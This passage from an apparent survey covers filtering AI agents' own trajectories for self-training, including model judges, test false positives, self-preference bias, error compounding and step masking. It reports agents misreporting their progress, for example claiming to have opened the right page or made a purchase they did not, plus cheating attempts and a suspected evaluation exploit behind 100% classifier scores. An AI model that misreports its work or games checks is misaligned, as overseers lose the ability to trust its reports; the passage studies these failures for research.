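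In 55% of the tasks that the models judged, at least one test would also fail a correct fix, often because it required behaviour that the bug report never mentioned. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too hard for an agent may therefore just have a bad test.

One task called for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying its wording, but the test required the original programmers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one batch added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only that test. A filter would keep only the two that passed, and training on them would teach the agent to recall existing code.

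To measure the effect on training, the researchers compared reinforcement learning on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests also pass wrong patches, so they could not have shown whether the agent wrote fewer of them.

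### Trained scoring models

A trained scoring model, such as the reward model that Gulcehre and colleagues used for translations, learns from attempts that people or tests have already judged. Unlike a unit test, it has a threshold that the developer can raise to accept fewer trajectories with higher precision.

A trained scoring model receives only the record of the attempt, so it misses any part of the environment's state that the record omits. It also inherits the mistakes in its training labels. For example, a scoring model trained on SWE-Gym's test results would learn to give high scores to many wrong patches. It is most reliable on trajectories like those it was trained on, but the agent's trajectories change with every round of self-training.

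### General model judges

A general model judge is an ordinary language model that is given the task and a record of the attempt, and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. It doesn't require a separate checking program for each task, and it can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form.

*AgentRewardBench* tested 12 model judges against expert labels. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, was right about 69.8% of the runs it marked as successes, and it recognized 83.1% of the actual successes. Judges therefore tended to overestimate agents' success rates, while the checking programs underestimated them. For an agent based on GPT-4o, the success rate on *WebArena* was 42.3% according to the experts, 50.0% according to the judge and 25.6% according to the programs.

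Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one case, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal but stopped without ordering it, and the judge described it as purchased. Judges also overlooked the final action. One agent correctly looked up a driving time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge passed it because the time had been on the screen.

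Better design and newer models have since reduced false positives. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, so it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion instead of reading all of them at once. It wrongly passed 1% of the failed attempts in a set of 140 trajectories that the researchers also used during development, and 8% in a set of 106 others. An older judge using GPT-4o passed 45% and 60%, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut these figures to 10% and 28%. However, the new judge is strict enough that it also rejected about a third of the successful attempts in each set.

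*ANCHOR* (2026) also checked a judge used to filter training data. People reviewed 100 trajectories after the judge had filtered them and agreed with it on 87.

### AgentHorizon: long tasks in near-identical pairs

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer records. Annotators wrote pairs of desktop tasks that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves doing both. Each recording is a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other, so swapping the instructions produces failures that look complete and competent. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps. In one 115-step failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it exactly as requested.

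The hard subset contains 528 cases that the researchers chose because three open models often misjudged them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how each judge would perform as a filter if only 10% of an agent's attempts succeeded and every failure were as subtle as those in this subset.

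| Judge | Successes kept | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 25% |

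Gemini and Qwen have almost the same balanced accuracy, but a filter using Gemini would have twice the precision of one using Qwen. When choosing a judge for filtering, the share of failures it rejects is therefore a better first criterion than its overall score. Giving judges tools to open particular screenshots, instead of the whole record at once, helped GPT-5.5 but lowered Qwen's score to 70.4%. On the easier subset, all five judges scored between 84% and 96%.

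The benchmark divides failures into three types. In a critical mistake, the agent misses the main goal. In a misunderstanding, it follows a plausible but wrong reading of the request. In a bad side effect, it achieves the goal but also does something harmful or risky that nobody requested, such as posting to an all-staff channel. The next table shows how often, across the whole benchmark, judges with tools both rejected a failure and named its type correctly.

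| Judge | Critical mistake | Misunderstanding | Bad side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 72.9% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 87.3% | 7.3% |

A judge can have a low figure for side effects and still reject most of the trajectories that contain them. GPT-5.5 failed to reject only 30 of the 301 failures in the hard subset, and 107 of the 301 were side effects, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107, often under the wrong label. A filter that only keeps or drops whole trajectories doesn't use the label, but a developer who wanted to remove harmful behaviour in particular would need it to be correct.

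On long tasks, the end state is weak evidence of whether the agent succeeded. A judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the list of actions but no screenshots, it scored 57.7%. Judges that rely mainly on the last page, as several in *AgentRewardBench* did, are therefore poorly suited to long tasks.

These failures are unusual because people produced them, each by competently doing a related task instead of the assigned one. Real agents also loop, crash and drift off task, which should be easier to spot. But they also write false accounts of their progress, which misled the earlier judges, and these recordings contain no such accounts.

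### When the model judges itself

Using the same model as agent and judge in self-training requires no outside feedback, but the judge then has the same blind spots as the agent. For example, a model that misreads a request for a travel time and reports a distance is likely to misread the request again when it judges the answer.

Suppose that out of 100 failures, 60 are random slips and 40 come from a mistaken assumption. The judge passes 10% of the slips, but it passes 90% of the other failures because it shares the assumption. That leaves 6 slips and 36 assumption errors in the filtered data. Filtering therefore raises the share of failures that come from the assumption from 40% to 86%, so training concentrates on the mistakes that the model is least able to detect.

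In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias in judgments that can be checked objectively. Twelve models wrote code, and each then judged whether its own and the others' code would pass particular tests. On tests that the code failed, GPT-5 marked its own code as passing about 20 times as often as code by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and for several Gemma and Qwen models it was close to 1 or statistically indistinguishable from it.

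The ratio of 20 can mislead because it compares two kinds of rare error. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall. The ratio also doesn't show whether GPT-5 favours its own style or repeats the reasoning that produced the faulty code, but the faulty code passes the filter in either case.

Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own answers higher because they are better, and that many earlier measurements did not account for this. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. *UDA* (2025) also found that some models overrate their own answers and others underrate them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that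 all the judges of image-related answers favoured their own to some degree. Self-preference is common but not universal, so a developer would have to measure it in the model used as the judge. The studies of code and text used single responses, so the size of the effect on long trajectories is uncertain.

A judge from another model family should help to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's. *Play Favorites* found that GPT and Claude judges also favour models from their own families. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of judges from five families on an instruction-following test, the bias fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Some bias remained, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

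However, a judge from a different company is not necessarily independent of the agent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made those models. An agent fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's trajectories may have picked up GPT-4.1's habits, so a GPT judge may not be independent. Requiring judges from two model families to agree is safer but leaves many cases undecided, including 37.3% of patches in the SWE-Gym audit.

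### How far people agree

Human verdicts are the standard for all these measurements, but reviewing long trajectories is slow and expensive. People see the same information as model judges and better understand what a user would want, but they also miss details in long records.

In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of the trajectories checked, all from one agent on *WebArena*. Rosset and colleagues found less agreement when they had two people label each of 106 web trajectories. The two labels for the outcome matched 79.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels for whether the agent had worked properly, regardless of the outcome, matched 72.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45.

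Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 0.78 to 0.94, for labels on failed terminal runs. But their annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar.

The same issue affects the claim by Rosset and colleagues that their judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The judge's kappa of 0.58 was measured against labels that annotators finalized after reading its verdict and reasoning. Against their earlier, independent labels, its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. Annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts after reading the reasoning, nearly all from success to failure. One annotator wrote that the judge had exposed real gaps, such as an agent recommending a cleaning service without confirming that it offered weekly visits, but persuasion may explain some of the other changes.

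Even settled labels can be disputed. An expert on the *AgentRewardBench* team re-examined 30 trajectories that the benchmark counts as successes and rejected 8. In one, the task was to open the item pictured in a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen a screenshot from a phone. *AgentHorizon*'s reviewers excluded 327 of its 850 candidate successes because they could not resolve doubts about them, even though a person had written the instruction for each task and then recorded the task.

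## Filtered against unfiltered self-training: the experiments

Even an imperfect filter usually raises the share of successes in the training data. Few studies of long tasks have trained the same model on its own trajectories with and without a filter to test whether filtering produces a better agent. The 2024 study of web agents did not train its model on the unfiltered attempts, and most later comparisons filter trajectories from a stronger model. The measured benefit of filtering ranges from less than one percentage point to more than twenty.

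### The 2024 web agent study

Patel and colleagues had Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, attempt each of the 812 *WebArena* tasks once. It completed 58 of them, or 7.14%. Their unsupervised filter dropped attempts with website errors, admissions of failure or commands that the program could not read. It also dropped attempts whose final answer was empty, was "N/A" or started with "No".

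The filter also happened to keep 58 attempts, but only 25 were successes. The counts below follow from the researchers' reported precision and recall.

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 25 | 33 | 58 |
| Failures | 33 | 721 | 754 |

Filtering raised the share of successes from 7% to 43%, although it discarded more than half of the successes. Discarding some of them may have helped. An agent that answers "N/A" to every task succeeds on 38 *WebArena* tasks (4.68%). The filter drops all "N/A" answers, which loses correct refusals but avoids training the agent to give up.

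From the kept attempts, the researchers drew a balanced set of first, middle and last steps, at most 232 by their published algorithm. They then fine-tuned the model separately on three mixtures:

- Mixture A contained only steps from the kept attempts.
- Mixture B added an equal number of invented examples. For each one, the model made up a task, a web page and the next action, such as choosing a plan on the website of the writing tool Grammarly. Nothing checked whether the action was right.
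- Mixture C contained only the invented examples.

The researchers also grouped the tasks into 136 skills, such as finding a driving time or replying to a forum post. They counted an agent as having a skill if it completed at least one task in that group that the idle agent would fail.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completion rate | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 38 | 4.68% | 0 |
| Original model | 58 | 7.14% | 21 |
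| Mixture A | 72 | 8.87% | 26 |
| Mixture B | 76 | 9.36% | 26 |
| Mixture C | 50 | 6.16% | 23 |
| Mixture A, second round | 68 | 8.37% | 23 |

The paper's headline 31% improvement is the relative gain from 7.14% to 9.36%, an absolute gain of 2.2 percentage points, or 18 tasks. A rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for this difference, so part of it could be due to chance. The original model completed only 20 more tasks than the idle agent, so self-training had little ability to build on.

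Despite the net gain, the agents lost some skills. Mixture A added nine and removed four, and Mixture B added ten and removed five. One of Mixture B's new skills was finding the minimum travel time by car, the map task used as an example earlier. All three agents lost the ability to subscribe to the shop's newsletter and to open the code changes waiting for the user's review. Chance probably explains some of these changes, because a single success counts as a skill and the model chose its actions with some randomness.

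Mixture C is the closest the study comes to a test of unfiltered data. The agent trained on it completed fewer tasks than the original model, took about 1.6 times as many steps as the agent trained on Mixture A and produced almost four times as many invalid actions. But the model had invented the web pages as well as the actions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Isolating that effect would have required training on steps from all 812 attempts.

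The second round brought no further gain. Patel and colleagues filtered the new agent's attempts and used the original model's attempt wherever the new agent's failed the filter. The kept set grew from 58 to 131 trajectories, but its precision fell from 43% to 25%. The reported figures imply that the filter still kept 43% of successes, while the share of failures it kept rose from 4% to 13%. Pooling attempts from two models explains some of the increase, because a failed task had two chances to enter the set. The rest fits the earlier calculation, in which training on failures that pass a filter produces more failures of the same kind.

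The scores also come from tasks the agent had practised. The filter used no reference answers, so the agent did not learn them from the training data, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to new tasks or websites. The researchers' warning about reinforcing incorrect actions applies to their own data, because 33 of the 58 trajectories the filter kept were failures.

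The completion rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, the strongest baseline when *WebArena* appeared, solved about 14% of the tasks. By 2025, an agent based on GPT-4o reached 42.3%, as judged by experts in *AgentRewardBench*, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. A two-point gain from 7% is weak evidence of how the method would affect an agent that already completes most of its tasks.

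### A coding agent trained on its own long trajectories

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) provides the missing comparison, with a much stronger model and much longer tasks. It uses GLM-4.6, an open-weight model that solved 60.8% of SWE-bench Verified before further training. The tasks come from pull requests in nine public code repositories. A pull request is a proposed code change that other programmers review before accepting. The researchers linked up to five related pull requests into a chain and had the agent implement them in order, carrying its own code from one stage to the next. Trajectories in the final dataset average 116 tool calls and 85,000 tokens.

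GLM-4.6 also judged the agent's patches, scoring each between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the patch that programmers had written. If a patch scored below 0.8, the agent received written comments and could revise it, for up to three rounds. The researchers discarded trajectories whose patches still scored below 0.8.

They then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories with and without this filter, using the same 1,181 task descriptions.

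| Benchmark | Original model | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 60.8% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Toolathlon (using many software tools) | 15.7% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 52.2% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 6.2% | 4.6% | 16.9% |
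| Average | 40.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |

Unfiltered training halved the average score, while filtered training raised it by 1.6 points. In this experiment, the filter did far more to prevent damage than to improve scores. Two of the five scores fell slightly even with the filter, and without SciCode the average would have dropped from 49.1% to 48.5%. All the reported SciCode scores are multiples of 1/65, so the gain there is probably 7 problems out of 65.

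The size of the collapse is surprising, because training on a model's own unfiltered samples should change nothing on average. The paper attributes it to noise in the data that made the model unlearn what it knew. But the published settings are two passes over the data in batches of 64, so if each task description produced one trajectory, training consisted of only about 37 small updates, which seems too few for random drift to do so much damage. A more plausible cause is a fault that many of the unfiltered trajectories shared, such as malformed tool calls or stopping too early, though the paper doesn't report what those trajectories looked like.

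Another result suggests that failed attempts are only part of the problem. The researchers built a variant from isolated pull requests instead of chains, apparently with the same filter. Training on its 2,786 trajectories cut the SWE-bench score to 16.6%. They say this is because isolated tasks don't teach an agent to plan and to correct its work over several stages. That could explain why the training didn't help, but it is harder to see why it would make the model worse.

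### How human work entered the loop

The paper calls this process self-distillation and attributes the gains solely to the model's own exploration of well-chosen tasks. No stronger model produced the trajectories, but the judge could see the human-written patch, so the filter is supervised in the terms used here. GLM-4.6 only had to compare two patches, which is easier than deciding without a reference whether its own patch was right.

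Human work also influenced what the agent produced. A language model wrote the task descriptions, including which files to work on, from the programmers' patches. The agent then received the judge's feedback on where its patch differed from the human one, so some kept trajectories contain corrections based on the programmers' solution. The paper doesn't report whether the unfiltered trajectories included the same feedback. If they did not, the experiment measures the combined effect of filtering and feedback. To separate the two, the researchers could train on a third set of trajectories, produced with the feedback but without the 0.8 threshold.

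### 239 trajectories against 66,000

The paper's best-known result compares GLM-4.6 fine-tuned on 239 of its own filtered trajectories with GLM-4.6 fine-tuned on 66,000 trajectories from SWE-smith, a public dataset in which the agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tested two other sets of teacher data. The averages below cover the previous five benchmarks and the airline part of τ²-bench.

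| Training data | Trajectories | Average | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.1% | 60.8% | 15.7% |
| Own, filtered | 239 | 47.5% | 63.2% | 23.1% |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 37.3% | 40.4% | 9.3% |
| CodeAgent | 59,939 | 28.1% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 43.6% | 61.8% | 0.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of more than 148% over the model trained with SWE-smith. That figure matches only the Toolathlon result, where the paper's model scores 23.1% and the SWE-smith model scores 9.3%. The average difference across the six benchmarks is 10.2 percentage points.

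The SWE-smith data may have included many failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent's own trajectories are hundreds of times more valuable than a teacher's. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the public SWE-smith collection as about 25,000 trajectories, of which 61% did not solve the task. *daVinci-Agency* gives the number of trajectories as 66,000 and doesn't mention removing failures. The comparison may therefore be between filtered data from the model itself and largely unfiltered data from a teacher.

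The amount of training also differed, since the same settings imply about 7 updates for the 239 trajectories and about 2,000 for the 66,000. After seven small updates, an agent stays close to the original GLM-4.6 and keeps most of its abilities, but 2,000 updates towards an older model's behaviour can replace some of them.

CC-Bench allows a fairer comparison because it contains 260 trajectories from models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2. Training on it gives an average score 3.9 points lower than training on the agent's own data, and practically all of the difference comes from Toolathlon, one of the six benchmarks. The model trained on CC-Bench scored exactly zero on Toolathlon, while the original model scored 15.7%. This looks more like a problem with the format of tool calls than a lack of skill.

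Training on the 239 trajectories also gave better results than training on the larger filtered set from the previous experiment, averaging 45.0% against 42.1% on the five benchmarks used for both. The choice of source tasks therefore made a bigger difference than the gain from filtered training in that experiment.

### When a stronger model made the data

Failed trajectories do much less harm when they come from a stronger model. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different selections of trajectories from SWE-smith. The model solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 30.9% after training on 5,000 successful trajectories, about 28% after training on 5,000 failures, and 28.5% after training on all 10,000. The failures alone therefore produced almost nine-tenths of the gain that the successes did. A student at this level probably has to learn how to search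 a repository, edit files and run tests, and a competent agent demonstrates these skills even when its final patch is wrong.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, compared easier and harder tasks. They rebuilt working environments from old recordings of terminal agents and generated new tasks in them. Qwen3.7-Max attempted the tasks, and another agent wrote tests for each one. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B either on all the attempts or only on those that passed. The easier tasks involved a single codebase and took a median of 20 tool calls. The harder tasks, which took a median of 38, required the agent to study one codebase and reproduce one of its features in another.

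| | One codebase | Two codebases |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's attempts that passed | 72.3% | 49.2% |
| Trajectories without the filter | 35,100 | 7,100 |
| Trajectories with the filter | 25,400 | 3,500 |
| Student's score without the filter | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| Student's score with the filter | 56.4% | 55.4% |

The scores are averages over six runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks. The untrained student scored 46.2%. The filter made no measurable difference on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones it raised the score by 2.2 points while discarding half of the data.

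Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They trained only one model for each condition, and the standard error of the 2.2-point difference is about 1.4 points if the spreads they report are standard deviations over the six runs. The tests may also have rejected some correct solutions, which would make the trajectories labelled as failures better than they appear.

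In the same study, which agent produced the data mattered much more than filtering. When the researchers trained the student directly on 35,800 of the old recordings, its average score over two agent programs fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had Qwen3.7-Max redo the tasks behind those recordings and trained the student on its unfiltered attempts, which raised the score to 52.1%. Switching agents thus changed the score by 15.4 points, while filtering changed it by at most 2.2. Wu and colleagues credit the stronger and more consistent teacher, although the rebuilt environments and cleaned-up task descriptions may also have helped.

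### Filtering by behaviour and by result

A long trajectory can succeed despite bad habits or fail despite sensible work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives this instruction to the model that filters terminal trajectories: "Final success or failure is not sufficient to determine training value."

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested the two criteria separately. Their agents learn to train small language models, which involves choosing data, running the training and examining the results over several hours. Frontier models provided the trajectories. The filter for behaviour removed those with recurring faults, such as:

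- changing the training method repeatedly without looking at where the small model went wrong
- misconfiguring the marker that tells the small model when to stop writing
- failing to submit a final model in the required format.

The filter for results required the small model to have measurably improved. The researchers also removed attempts they identified as cheating.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was fine-tuned on the trajectories that passed each filter, and on those that passed both. The test, PostTrainBench-Lite, has 12 combinations of a small model and a target benchmark. A score of 0 means that the agent did not improve the small model, and 100 means that the small model matched the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

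| Filter | Score | Small models improved | Settings with a completed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Behaviour only | 30.7 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Result only | 26.1 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Both | 53.3 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The agent trained on trajectories filtered only by result sometimes failed to complete any training run, which suggests that it had copied careless procedures from trajectories that happened to succeed. Filtering only by behaviour avoided this, but it kept trajectories that were tidy and achieved little. The agent trained with both filters scored far higher than either of the others, although it improved only one or two more of the small models. Most of its lead came from larger gains on two of the four target benchmarks. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were 12 settings and no reported repeats.

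Gao and colleagues did not train on unfiltered trajectories, so their results can't show how much either filter helped compared with no filter. The training tasks included many difficult mathematical problems, but attempts at them rarely improved the small model, so filtering by result removed most of those attempts. The agent trained with both filters then scored zero on the competition mathematics benchmark AIME 2025. Filtering teacher data therefore also removes tasks that are never solved.

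Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) included an unfiltered condition in *ML-AutoResearch*. GPT-5 attempted automatically generated machine learning tasks, each of which came with a working but improvable program. The researchers compared training on all the attempts, on only those that did not score too far below the average for their task, and on only those that beat the supplied program. They report that the last option worked best.

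The detailed results are less decisive. Keeping only attempts that beat the supplied program did better than no filtering on 9 of 13 test tasks and worse on 4. If the filter had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 13% of the time. Several of the nine wins are tiny, such as 18.26 seconds against 18.35 on a test of speed. Two of the largest wins are on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the agent's classifier reached exactly 100% accuracy. Genuine classifiers don't achieve that on these datasets, so the agent may have found a flaw in the evaluation.

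### What separates large effects from small ones

The table compares the experiments that have an unfiltered condition and an overall score. Changes are in percentage points on each study's own benchmarks, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Who made the trajectories | Failures in the unfiltered data | Change after unfiltered training | Further change with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
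| GLM-4.6, for itself | Not reported | −20.0 | +21.6 |
| A stronger model, tasks with one codebase | 28% | +9.8 | +0.4 |
| A stronger model, tasks with two codebases | 51% | +7.0 | +2.2 |
| A stronger model, bug fixes from SWE-smith | 50% | +21.5 | +2.4 |

Filtering matters more when an agent trains on its own trajectories than when it trains on a stronger model's. A stronger model's attempts contain behaviour that the student rarely or never produces, so the student can learn from them even when half of them fail, and filtering improves the data only modestly. An agent's own attempts contain only what it already does, so the new information has to come from the filter.

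Training on a stronger model's outputs does not always help, however. GLM-4.6 got worse after training on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Qwen2.5-Coder improved more than fourfold on data from the same collection. The most obvious difference is where the two models started. Before training, GLM-4.6 solved 60.8% of SWE-bench Verified, which left it more room to get worse, while Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.0%.

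Unfiltered self-training doesn't always cause a collapse either. It improved the model in the experiment described earlier, where each example was one short program and the researchers had chosen the sampling settings deliberately. *daVinci-Agency* trained on trajectories with a hundred or more tool calls and doesn't report its sampling settings. It is also the only direct test here of training an agent on its own long trajectories, and apparently a single run, so its 20-point loss shows that unfiltered self-training can do harm but isn't a reliable estimate of the usual effect.

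The share of failed attempts also matters, because a filter can only help by removing attempts. On the easier tasks in *Terminal-Universe*, 28% of the attempts failed, and removing them changed almost nothing. The web agent in the 2024 study failed on 93% of its attempts, so unfiltered training data would have been almost entirely failures. Agents usually fail more often on longer tasks, so filtering is more valuable there but also less precise, as calculated earlier.

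The benefit of filtering also depends on how different failed trajectories are from successful ones. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label every step in their 10,000 trajectories without telling it which attempts had succeeded. It marked 7.1% of the steps in failed trajectories as harmful, compared with 4.1% in successful ones. The labels are rough, since the model found only 28% of the harmful steps that people had marked in a small sample. But they suggest that discarding the failures helped so little because most of the steps in them were usable and the successful trajectories also contained mistakes.

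## Errors inside long trajectories

A filter that checks only the outcome keeps the mistakes in successful trajectories and discards the good steps in failed ones. This matters more as tasks get longer, because successful trajectories become rare if the agent can't repair its mistakes, and contain more repaired mistakes if it can.

### Rare successes or flawed ones

Suppose each step is right with probability $p = 0.99$ and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of success after $t$ steps is $p^t$, which is 90% at 10 steps, 37% at 100 and 0.7% at 500. With four attempts at a 500-step task, the agent would have less than a 3% chance of producing a successful trajectory to train on.

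In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length. With per-step accuracy $p$, the success rate falls to $s$ at about $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes half of 69-step tasks, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes half of 693-step tasks. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never corrects itself.

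Suppose instead that 5% of steps are mistakes and the agent repairs 90% of them. Only an unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt, so each step has a 0.5% chance of ruining it.

| Steps | Attempts that succeed | Mistakes in an average success | Successes with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 100 | 61% | 4.5 | 1% |
| 500 | 8% | 23 | Practically none |

Mistakes make up 5% of all steps and 4.5% of the steps in successful attempts, so the outcome filter barely lowers the mistake rate. Similarly, 4.1% of the steps in Slinko and colleagues' successful trajectories were marked as harmful.

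### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models answered without written reasoning, and most were almost always right in the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

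Accuracy on individual turns also declined. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a set share of which were wrong. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by them.

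For agents that don't reason before acting, the $p^t$ formula therefore overestimates the chance of success, and mistakes probably cluster. Most current agents do reason, and adding numbers is far simpler than their usual work, so the size of the effect on real tasks is uncertain.

### What an outcome filter does to a single action

As before, let $h$ be the agent's history and $\pi(a\mid h)$ the probability that it takes action $a$ next. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the chance of eventual success after that action, and $V(h)$ the average chance of success over all the actions the agent might take. Bayes' rule gives the share of successful attempts passing through $h$ that include action $a$:

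$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h)=P(a\mid h,\text{success})=\frac{\pi(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

If training reproduces the kept data exactly, an action's share of that data becomes its new probability. Filtering therefore multiplies the action's probability by its chance of leading to success, divided by the average chance. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) studied the same update for general rewards, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) worked out how quickly it converges.

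Suppose an agent takes a bad action 30% of the time. It succeeds in 40% of attempts after the bad action and in 80% otherwise. Its overall success rate is $0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.8=0.68$, so one round of filtering and training reduces the bad action's probability to $0.3\times0.4/0.68$, or 18%. A second round reduces it to 10% and a third to 5%, provided that the two success rates stay the same. Each round halves the odds of the bad action because 40% is half of 80%.

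Outcome filtering does much less to prevent mistakes that the agent can usually repair, and its effect on a mistake shrinks as the agent gets better at repairing it. If the success rate after the bad action were 78% instead of 40%, one round would reduce the action's probability only from 30% to 29.5%, and halving its odds would take 28 rounds. Filtering would leave the probability of a redundant action unchanged if the action didn't affect the outcome.

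Brun and Sun prove that, under mild conditions, repeated rounds of filtering and training converge to the best behaviour that uses only actions the original agent sometimes took, because actions it never took keep a probability of zero. For a single decision, the gap to that best behaviour shrinks geometrically, but progress can be very slow when the second-best action is almost as good as the best. These results assume exact success rates, which a developer can only estimate from a limited number of attempts.

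### Why small samples copy bad steps

Two attempts at a long task rarely share the same history after the first few steps. The estimate of $Q(h,a)$ therefore often rests on one attempt, so it is either 0 or 1. If the only successful attempt at a task includes a bad action, the training data always presents that action as correct.

If the success rates in the example were a tenth as high, at 4% after the bad action and 8% otherwise, their ratio would be unchanged. The formula would still predict that filtering reduces the share of trajectories with the bad action from 30% to 18%. But with four attempts per task, only about a quarter of tasks would produce any success. In 16% of those, every success would contain the bad action, compared with 3% at the original success rates.

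Training on many tasks can average out these accidents. If the same choice occurs in thousands of tasks and the model treats them alike, only 18% of the examples it learns from contain the bad action. Mistakes specific to one website or code repository don't average out this way.

One response is to filter trajectories by behaviour as well as by result, as Gao and colleagues did. *ClawTrack* (2026) does this with trajectories from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, keeping a trajectory only if the result is correct and a model judge gives the process an average score of at least 0.65. This can remove trajectories that succeeded by luck, but it still keeps or drops each trajectory as a whole.

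### Masking the bad steps

A developer can instead leave a bad step in the trajectory but exclude it from the loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ is 0 for a bad step and 1 for any other, so training doesn't make the bad action more likely. The action remains in the history $h_t$ of later steps, so the model still learns what to do after such a mistake.

Slinko and colleagues called this Step Rejection Fine-Tuning and tested it on the teacher's SWE-smith trajectories described earlier. Labeling 5,000 trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $660, or about 13 cents each. The table adds the effect of masking to the two earlier scores on SWE-bench Verified.

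| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| The successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in all trajectories | 29.4% |

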